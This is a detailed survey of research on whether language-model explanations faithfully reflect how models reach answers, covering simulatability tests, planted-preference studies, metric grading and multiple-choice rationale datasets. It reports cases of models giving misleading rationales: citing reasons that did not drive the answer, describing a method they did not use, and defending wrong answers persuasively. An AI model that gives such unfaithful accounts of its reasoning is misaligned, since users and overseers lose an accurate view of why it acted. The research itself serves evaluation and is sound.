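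"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" introduces CC-SHAP, which compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It requires no edits to the input and works for explanations written before or after the answer. The paper claims that CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings than earlier tests do, but describes it, like them, as a measure of self-consistency.

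Whether larger models seem more faithful depends on the test. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that the success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size. These results need not conflict. A larger model is more likely to reach its answer without written reasoning, so truncating the reasoning changes the answer less often. It may also be better at working out which edit would change its answer.

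## Testing a rationale against the model's other answers and against planted reasons

A rationale that correctly describes why a model chose an answer should help people predict how the model will answer related questions. In a prediction test, one observer reads a question, the model's answer and its rationale, then guesses how the model will answer a related question. Another observer guesses without seeing the rationale, and the difference in their accuracy shows how much the rationale helped.

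In the earlier example of the professor who favors (d), the related question could be the sun question without the professor. An observer who had read GPT-3's sentence would predict (d). If the model picked (a) instead, the wrong prediction would expose the omission, even if the observer had never suspected one.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls it counterfactual simulation when an observer uses a rationale to predict the model's answer to a related question, and forward simulation when the observer predicts the answer to the question the rationale was written for. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is a forward test. An observer who copies the answer out of the rationale will be wrong in a counterfactual test whenever the model answers the related question differently.

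### Human observers

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran the test with people. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is not commonly eaten. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

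People can disagree about what a rationale implies, so the researchers turned the guess into a question of logic. Annotators decided whether the original question, answer and explanation together entailed an answer to the new question. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks, and annotators set such cases aside. The explanation then gets two scores:

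- precision = the share of the remaining questions on which the model answered as the annotators inferred
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of those questions

Generality is higher for explanations that apply to many different questions. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", though it may well be less precise.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten related questions for each explanation of an answer in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Three people judged each question, and their average kappa was 0.50, which is moderate but compares well with the agreement in most studies of completeness. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. Writing the explanation before rather than after answering made no clear difference.

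To check their test, Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect explanations that are known to be wrong. Plausibility ratings could not have replaced the test, because their correlation with precision was about 0.01, while different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39.

People can do this task because they only have to draw a conclusion from the rationale, which takes common knowledge and some care. They can't judge faithfulness just by reading the rationale, because they lack information about the model. The model's actual answer supplies that information by showing whether their conclusion was right.

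But a precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because an observer who saw only the question and the answer might also have predicted most of the model's other answers.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. Their observers are five language models, and each makes two predictions about every related question. Both times it sees the original question and the explained model's answer to it, but only the second time does it see the explanation. With accuracy written as a fraction, the score is:

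NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in observers' prediction accuracy that the explanations produced. Observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. That is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

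The questions came from seven datasets, six of them tables of records. A typical question describes a patient's age, sex, chest pain and test results and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The related question uses another real record that differs in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 models, including several leading models from early 2026. The table shows six of the 18.

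| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

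Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but not among the commercial models. The Qwen models' explanations for the user predicted their behavior better than their much longer chains of thought did.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers guess wrong after reading it. The last column gives the rate, which ranged from about 6% to 15% across the ten models they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

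The label is slightly too strong, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right before they read the explanation. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct an existing mistake rather than caused a new one.

A model's inconsistency also limits how well any explanation can help someone predict its answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of attempts and "no" in the rest, nobody can predict a single answer with more than 80% accuracy. To find this limit, the researchers had two models answer the related questions many times. An observer who always predicted the most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were about 35% for both, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

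### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each family, the models' own explanations gave an NSG of 30% to 36%, and the substitutes gave 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family, and the difference was statistically significant in all five.

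In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models made different predictions about a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five observers correctly predicted a model's answer for this second employee when given that model's own explanation, but got it wrong when given the other model's explanation.

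Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The consistent advantage supports this, but it is small. The substitutes produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of what the observers learned was available to an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. The models may weigh factors such as symptoms and salaries in similar ways. Part of the advantage could also come from a model drawing on its own reasoning text when it writes the explanation. The Gemma models write no such text, and their advantage was the smallest.

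Explanations also made observers less likely to wrongly predict that the explained model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, Qwen3-32B as an observer made this error 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. The other four observers also made the error less often with explanations. A confident explanation might have this effect even if its reasons were wrong. Researchers could measure this by giving observers an explanation that only restates the answer confidently.

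### Whether people gain as much

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also compared predictions made with and without explanations. Their 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations of StrategyQA questions. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

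That combination is worrying because a reader who gains a lot of confidence and almost no accuracy is worse off than before. One participant read in an explanation that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the case to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

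Language models gained far more in the same study. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weak LLM judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve because it already predicted well without explanations. Judges could decline to infer an answer, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, an LLM judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the people only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but their observers were judging entailment, not guessing freely. The large gains measured with LLM judges therefore can't be used to estimate how much human readers learn.

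LLM observers can also predict a model's answers well without learning anything about the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that sort texts into categories, such as occupations or emotions. The explained model had labeled half of the test texts wrongly, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Observers that were told only the names of the categories scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations usually made little difference to the scores.

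Hiding the category names did not solve the problem, because the best explanations were then ones that merely revealed which name belonged to which hidden label. Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the model's errors and including a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the labels, to see whether it outperforms the others.

### What the prediction test depends on

The result of a prediction test depends heavily on which related questions the researcher chooses. Mayne and colleagues found an average NSG of 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, explanations from one Gemma model had an NSG of −30.4%. NSG also fell as the related records became less similar to the original. In Hong and Roth's study, people gained six percentage points on questions with added context and lost two on questions written by GPT-3.5.

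If the related question is too distant, the observer can't predict the model's answer without knowing its other beliefs about the world. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model compares two weights to explain why it answered that a hummingbird outweighs a pea. To predict whether it would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer wouldn't include.

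Most of Mayne and colleagues' evidence comes from short descriptions built from tables, each with two possible answers. They also tried BBQ, a set of three-option questions about social stereotypes, using related questions written by a language model. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far lower than on the main datasets. It is unclear whether the questions, the subject or the method of changing them caused the drop.

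A rationale can also help observers predict a model's behavior without describing the process behind it. For example, a lending model might decide by postcode but cite income. If the two usually go together, observers who believe the rationale will mostly predict correctly. They will be wrong about a rich applicant from a poor postcode, so the test catches the false reason only if it includes such applicants. Conversely, a faithful account can be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of the model's weights, which describes the model perfectly but from which a reader learns nothing. A more ordinary example is GPT-5.2's explanation that it had picked "arbitrarily" between two equivalent crashes, which may well be true but scores nothing under NSG.

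NSG is therefore good evidence that a set of rationales carries information about a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that any one of them is faithful. It also doesn't separate omissions from false statements, so a researcher has to examine the failed predictions to tell them apart. Mayne and colleagues did this for one income question and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, although the model's answer changed when those details changed.

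### Planting the reasons

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a model whose reasons they already know. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to +100. The character takes the option with the higher total:

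score of an option = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here a is an attribute's value on a common scale, and w is its weight. For example, with only two attributes, Macbeth's weights might be +80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A bright condo with high ceilings (values 1 and 1) scores 40, and a dim one with low ceilings (0.3 and 0) scores 24, so he chooses the bright one. The models received 50 such choices per character but not the weights.

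The researchers then measured three things:

1. They had each model make 5,000 new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. These matched the planted weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
2. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind its choices.
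3. They put the same question to the original models, which had not learned the planted preferences. Their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

Random weights make this a strong design because a model couldn't succeed by guessing what most people want. Most people probably like high ceilings, but a character here was just as likely to dislike them. The model also couldn't infer the weights from its choices, since it never saw those choices in the conversation where it reported the weights.

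When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the models' accuracy on the other half rose to about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 for the best comparable result in people. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, since learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to state those weights. The task was also easier than writing a rationale that mentions the right factors unprompted, because the researchers asked for a number for each attribute.

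Another way to get a known answer is to trace the computation inside the model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the school method of carrying the 1. In a second case, a user suggested an answer to a trigonometry problem that the model could not compute. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the trace showed that the model had worked backward from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would lead to it. The tracing uses a simplified copy of the network, so it is strong evidence about these cases but not a full record of the computation.

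### Grading the faithfulness tests

Known reasons can also show whether a test of faithfulness works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two altered versions of a model, each with a different false belief. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer "no", one because it treats her as a researcher and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. The rationale "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, although the answer and the style are the same.

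A working test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The researchers call the share of pairs in which it does so causal diagnosticity:

D = (number of pairs where score(faithful) > score(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

Zaman and Srivastava graded seven tests on four tasks with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the results for the fact-checking task, where the alterations worked best, and the range across all eight task-model combinations. A test that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5. CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's measure of self-consistency, appears twice, once for explanations written before the answer and once for those written after.

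| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Range over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens (replace the reasoning with dots) | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation first | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32–0.94 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.35–0.90 |
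| Simulatability, same question | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Inserting random words in the question | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No test was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, with a significant advantage in five of the eight combinations, but its score of 0.56 means it picks the wrong explanation, or neither, almost half the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored very well on one model and much worse than guessing on the other.

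The scores in the last two rows are near zero because these tests can give an explanation only a few possible scores, so the two explanations usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The tests were uninformative here, but they did not systematically favor the unfaithful explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the yes-or-no version of early answering with a graded one, its score on Qwen's facts rose from 0.03 to 0.75.

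The grading depends on the alterations working. In the main experiments, the researchers altered a belief by stating the false fact in the prompt, then checked whether each version's explanation was more predictable to that version than the other explanation was. This was nearly always true for facts, but less than half the time for analogies about capital cities, so the extreme CC-SHAP scores of 0.94 and 0.32, both from the analogies, mean little. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves so that each would mention the altered belief.

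Every pair contrasts a true reason with a false one, so this study doesn't show whether any test can detect an omission. Researchers could adapt it by planting two reasons and comparing an explanation that gives both with one that gives only the first. The study also doesn't evaluate NSG, because the simulatability score in the table is the older kind, in which the observer predicts the answer to the same question.

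Other comparisons of faithfulness tests lack a known answer. Shen and colleagues graded theirs against experts' labels. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), part of Sun's thesis, measures how much existing tests agree when researchers train a model to do well on them. It does not claim that any of the tests is valid.

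### Reasons nobody planted

A planted reason is useful only if results with it help us understand the reasons that models pick up in ordinary training. Plunkett and colleagues tested this with 100 new characters whose preferences they had not planted. Training on the planted weights also improved the models' reports about these decisions, raising correlations from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70. This is encouraging, but without planted preferences, common sense could also explain accurate reports. A model that assumes most people like natural light may both choose and report accordingly, without any access to how it decides.

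Training on hints has carried over less well. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses an observer that reads a model's explanation and predicts which letter the model will choose on a changed multiple-choice question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report that this training improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

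Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes that no one had planted. Their system runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations, and flags unexpected behavior. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find out what makes the behavior more or less common. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses while explaining some code. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was unchanged, so the names had evidently caused the error.

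The researchers used these cases to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI observer saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped uncover behavior that researchers deliberately trained into models. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A method that finds planted reasons may therefore miss natural ones, so it should be tested on both.

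Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the natural cases, asking them whether a given edit would change their behavior. The models improved on new cases of the same kind and on planted hints they had never trained on. But a yes-or-no question about an edit already includes the suspected cause, while a model writing a rationale has to identify the cause without help. When the researchers trained models to explain the causes in their own words, the results were mixed.

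## What multiple-choice evaluations measure and leave out

The correct answer to a multiple-choice question is the best option, so a reason that supports one option may not show that it is better than the others. Ramnath and colleagues give an example about what bees are necessary for. GPT-3 picked "spread flower seeds" and wrote that pollination "helps the flowers reproduce and spread their seeds." That sentence supports another option, "Reproduction", just as well.

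Some questions don't need separate refutations. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) mentions one that asks whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Any fact that supports "lighter" also rules out "heavier". Similarly, a calculation that supports a single numerical answer rules out the others. Refutations matter most when several options are partly true, which is common in questions about everyday life.

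### The four requirements of ECQA

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, built the ECQA collection around four requirements. A good explanation should be:

- **comprehensive**: it contains all the information and reasoning needed to explain the answer, including common-sense facts that the question leaves out
- **refutation complete**: it also explains why each of the other options is wrong or less suitable
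- **minimal**: it contains nothing irrelevant or redundant, and in particular doesn't repeat the question
- **coherent**: it reads as connected, natural prose

"Comprehensive" here means roughly "evidentially complete" and is unrelated to the comprehensiveness score for highlights. None of the requirements concerns faithfulness. The annotators knew the correct answer and justified it, with no model involved.

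Before writing any prose, annotators listed individual facts that support the correct option and refute each of the others. The list is minimal if deleting any fact could leave the correct option unjustified or a wrong one unrefuted. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air". The fact supporting "air" is that a frisbee is a disc designed to skim through the air. The facts against the others are that a frisbee can be outside or in a park even when nobody is playing, and that it ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play.

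A frisbee in play is usually outside, so the option "outside" isn't false, only less specific than "air". The older CoS-E explanation for "air" is "A frisbee floats on air", which doesn't help a reader who was considering "outside".

ECQA covers 10,962 questions. On average, annotators listed about two facts for the correct option and just over four against the others, so two thirds of the facts are refutations. The finished explanations average 50 words, compared with seven in CoS-E.

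### A full rationale for the sun question

GPT-3's sentence about the sun was "The energy from the sun is renewable and reusable." A rationale for (d) that tries to meet all four requirements could read:

> The sun is our only star. Its energy is "reusable" in the loose sense that the sun keeps sending out more, so people can draw on it again and again. The supply isn't temporary, because the sun will shine for billions of years. Solar energy isn't expensive, because sunlight is free and only the equipment for collecting it costs money. "Inferior" doesn't fit because the question gives nothing to compare it with.

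This has 72 words, eight times as many as GPT-3's sentence. The first two sentences support (d), and each of the others deals with one rejected option.

Even here, the requirements conflict. Whether the first sentence is necessary or redundant depends on the reader. A strict editor might cut the sentence about "temporary" on the grounds that a supply people can draw on again and again is obviously not temporary. The refutation of "inferior" is the weakest because it shows only that nothing supports the option, not that the option is false. That is enough under ECQA's definition, which requires only that a rejected option be less suitable than the correct answer.

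### What the datasets provide

Most multiple-choice datasets offer much less than ECQA. Two sources that explain why options are wrong come from real exams. CasiMedicos publishes doctors' commentary on Spain's medical residency exam, and *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found commentary on at least two options for 123 official questions. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) uses the official explanations for English-language standardized tests to sort the wrong options in 10,576 questions into four types, such as those that contradict the text and those that result from a calculation error.

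| Dataset | Subject | Human-written reasons | Reasons against wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag | science, college subjects, everyday situations | none | no |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | a core science fact | no |
| QASC | school science | two facts to combine | no |
| WorldTree V2 | elementary science | a set of linked facts | no |
| CoS-E | everyday life | short free text | no |
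| ECQA | everyday life | list of facts and free text | yes |
| CasiMedicos | medicine | doctors' commentary | for some questions |
| English standardized tests | school and admissions tests | official explanations | yes, sorted by type |

The usual score for all of these is the share of questions on which the model picked the correct letter. An evaluator can also use the written reasons to grade rationales, but in most of the datasets they would help grade only the argument for the correct option. To grade the model's arguments against the other options, someone would first have to write refutations of those options.

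### How much the human explanations explain

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E to train models to answer more accurately, which may be why the dataset never required refutations. Aggarwal and colleagues had three judges compare CoS-E's explanations with ECQA's on 100 questions.

| Quality | ECQA better | CoS-E better | Both good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 79.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 7.0% |
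| Refutation complete | 84.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Minimal | 76.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Overall | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.0% |

ECQA's developers ran this comparison, and CoS-E is a weak baseline for refutations. The "both bad" column is more informative. It is highest for refutation completeness, so some ECQA explanations fail to refute the wrong options adequately, even though such refutations are what distinguish the collection. In a separate check, judges gave full marks to 83% of the samples for the facts supporting the correct option, but to only 67% for the facts against the others. Refuting the wrong options seems to be harder than supporting the right one, even for paid annotators with explicit instructions.

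Sun and colleagues independently tested whether the explanations tell people anything new. In their abstract, they report that 88% of ECQA's rationales give people additional background information, while 93% of CoS-E's do not. In their introduction, they say that 93% of ECQA's rationales do and only 12% of CoS-E's do, which means 88% of CoS-E's do not. The 88% and 93% appear to have been switched in one of the two places. One of the researchers also sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and found that 88% added no background, which fits the introduction better.

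The underlying experiments found a similarly large gap between ECQA's rationales and CoS-E's. When raters saw both rationales for 120 questions, they found background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA's and 30.0% of CoS-E's, one of which reads, in full, "This word is most relevant." In another test, the researchers wrote empty rationales that only restated the question with its answer filled in. Raters chose which rationale they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge, or rejected both. They chose ECQA's in 73% of cases and the empty one in 9%. When the choice was between CoS-E's and the empty one, they rejected both in 92% of cases.

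Adding background knowledge doesn't make a rationale complete, and these tests don't check whether refutations are true. ECQA's explanation of why adults use glue sticks in an office, and not in a classroom or at school, includes the claim that "Adults don't go to classroom and school". This addresses both rejected options, but the reason is false because teachers are adults who work in those places. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether a rationale addresses an option and whether the reason it gives is sound.

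### Defending another model's answer

ECQA's annotators always justified the correct answer, but a deployed system will sometimes have to explain a wrong one. Mishra, Rahman and colleagues studied both situations in *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (2024). A question-answering model called QAGNN chose the answers. GPT-3.5 then received each question with its options, QAGNN's choice and relevant facts from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. It wrote a rationale that supported the choice and refuted the other options, following examples written by the researchers.

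The paper uses "faithful rationalization" to mean that GPT-3.5 justified whatever answer QAGNN had chosen. GPT-3.5 had no information about how QAGNN made its choice, so its rationales had no reliable connection to QAGNN's reasoning and weren't faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

In the first study, crowd workers compared GPT-3.5's rationales with ECQA's for 250 CommonsenseQA questions that QAGNN had answered correctly. They preferred the GPT-3.5 rationales 67.2% of the time. (The paper gives 37.8% for ECQA's, so the two figures sum to 105%.) Workers rated GPT-3.5's refutations as more convincing and its justifications as more sufficient, but found its text more repetitive. They often disagreed (alpha was 0.13 for the overall preference).

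A second group rated GPT-3.5's rationales without a comparison, this time including questions from OpenBookQA. Average acceptability was just under 6 out of 7 on both datasets. How convincingly a rationale refuted the other options correlated strongly with acceptability, at 0.70 for CommonsenseQA and 0.80 for OpenBookQA. Raters may have valued refutations highly, or they may have formed one overall impression and scored everything to match. The second explanation is plausible because even grammar had a correlation of 0.62 with acceptability on OpenBookQA. Raters also gave a single score for all the refutations together, so it's impossible to tell from that score whether a rationale skipped one of the options.

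The third study included wrong answers from QAGNN. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, the prompt "forces the rationalizer" to support QAGNN's choice, even when that means arguing against the correct option. Twenty-two employees of an industrial research lab each answered 15 questions. After each question, they saw QAGNN's answer with GPT-3.5's rationale and rated the rationale from 1 (actively misleading) to 7 (helpful). QAGNN's accuracy was about 66% for half of the participants and about 90% for the others.

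Participants in the 66% group thought less of the rationales, even when they agreed with the answer. They also reported less confidence in the rationales and considered the system that wrote them less reliable. Mishra and colleagues conclude that defending wrong answers reduces trust. That is plausible, but no group saw the same wrong answers without rationales, so the errors alone could have had this effect. Losing trust is also a reasonable reaction to a system that is wrong a third of the time. The participants could recognize many of the mistakes because the questions were about common sense and elementary science, but a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer is more dangerous when readers can't tell that the answer is wrong.

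To avoid showing users rationales for wrong answers, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times and withheld the rationale if its most common answer differed from QAGNN's. This check stopped 58% of QAGNN's wrong answers on CommonsenseQA and 71% on OpenBookQA. These figures don't show how many correct answers it stopped. Mishra and colleagues warn that the check could create an illusion of competence, since users would see fewer of the system's mistakes.

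### What a correct letter can hide

Models can pick the correct letter by luck. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among n options on the rest, its accuracy will be about:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

If a model knows the answer to a fraction k = 0.6 of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. One in seven of its correct answers is then a lucky guess, and the model may give a confident rationale for each of them.

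Some exams penalize guessing. Spain's residency exam awards three points for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong one, so random guesses among four options gain nothing on average. The penalty corrects the total score but doesn't identify the lucky answers. Guessing also still gained points for the four models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested. Each model was right on 30% to 45% of the tenth of answers it was least confident in, above the 25% at which gains and losses cancel out.

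Partial knowledge improves the odds of picking the correct answer. A model that can reject "temporary" and "expensive" in the sun question, but can't choose between "inferior" and "reusable", will pick (d) half the time. A rationale like GPT-3's would not show that the model had rated (b) equally likely.

Models can also find the answer without reading the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag. People wrote that dataset's correct options and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

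The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the tests. They replaced all four options with copies of the correct one, or left them blank, so that a model could reliably name the right letter only if it remembered it. Accuracy was close to the baseline, so this kind of memorization explains little.

Stronger models can also answer correctly from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right this way. The models' written reasoning included some crude shortcuts, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones or guessed what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the correct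 answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw, because reconstructing the question takes skill. They are right about accuracy scores, and a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is given. But a rationale is unfaithful if it describes a different method from the one the model used, even if the model's actual method was skillful. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' written reasoning is only weak evidence of how the models chose their answers. In one of their checks, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, but reasoning that simply names the answer would pass this check too.

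The sun question has a weakness of this kind. "Temporary", "inferior" and "expensive" are all negative, and only "reusable" is positive. A model could pick (d) as the odd one out and then write a rationale about renewable energy. Nobody has shown that GPT-3 did this, but its rationale would look the same if it had. Balepur and colleagues (2025) describe a similar question about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, picked "car engine" because the others belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer picked the correct answer.

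Medical exams contain such cues too. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% on a Persian medical exam when given only the answer options, without the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The model did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%, where correct options tend to contain phrases like "informed consent" and options that propose withholding information from a patient are easy to rule out.

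### Right answers with unsound reasons

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians review the reasoning behind GPT-4V's answers to 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. But in 35.5% of its correct answers, a physician found a flaw in the rationale. Misreading the picture was the most common flaw (27.2%), followed by errors in reasoning (12.4%) and medical knowledge (8.9%).

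In one case, GPT-4V chose the right pupil disorder but gave no sound reason for excluding another disorder with the same sign. This is a failure of refutation completeness, but the review doesn't show how common such failures were. Its grading scheme counted both skipped steps and minor errors as "partially correct", so the 35.5% figure doesn't separate omissions from false statements.

In their 2026 study of the Spanish exam, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested refutations directly by having four open-weight models give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Llama 3.3 70B then compared each reason with a doctor's commentary and judged whether it was the same, different but valid, or wrong. The table covers questions the model answered correctly.

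| Model | Correct answers | At least one option rejected for a wrong reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% |

One question concerns an ex-smoker whose fingertips have recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis by falsely claiming that the disease doesn't usually cause clubbing. The doctor comments that the other conditions can cause it too, but not so suddenly. As with the frisbee, MedGemma used a false claim to rule out an option that is possible but fits less well. A student who read the explanation would learn that false claim, even though the answer is correct.

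The models were about as confident in these answers as in those with sound reasons, so confidence doesn't distinguish the two. The rates are also uncertain. No physician checked the judge, and it made at least one clear mistake, marking a correct reason as wrong because the option contained a negative. The differences among the three larger models could easily be chance. The drop from GPT-4V's 35.5% to Gemma's 13% isn't evidence of progress, because the exams, the graders and the definition of a flaw all differ.

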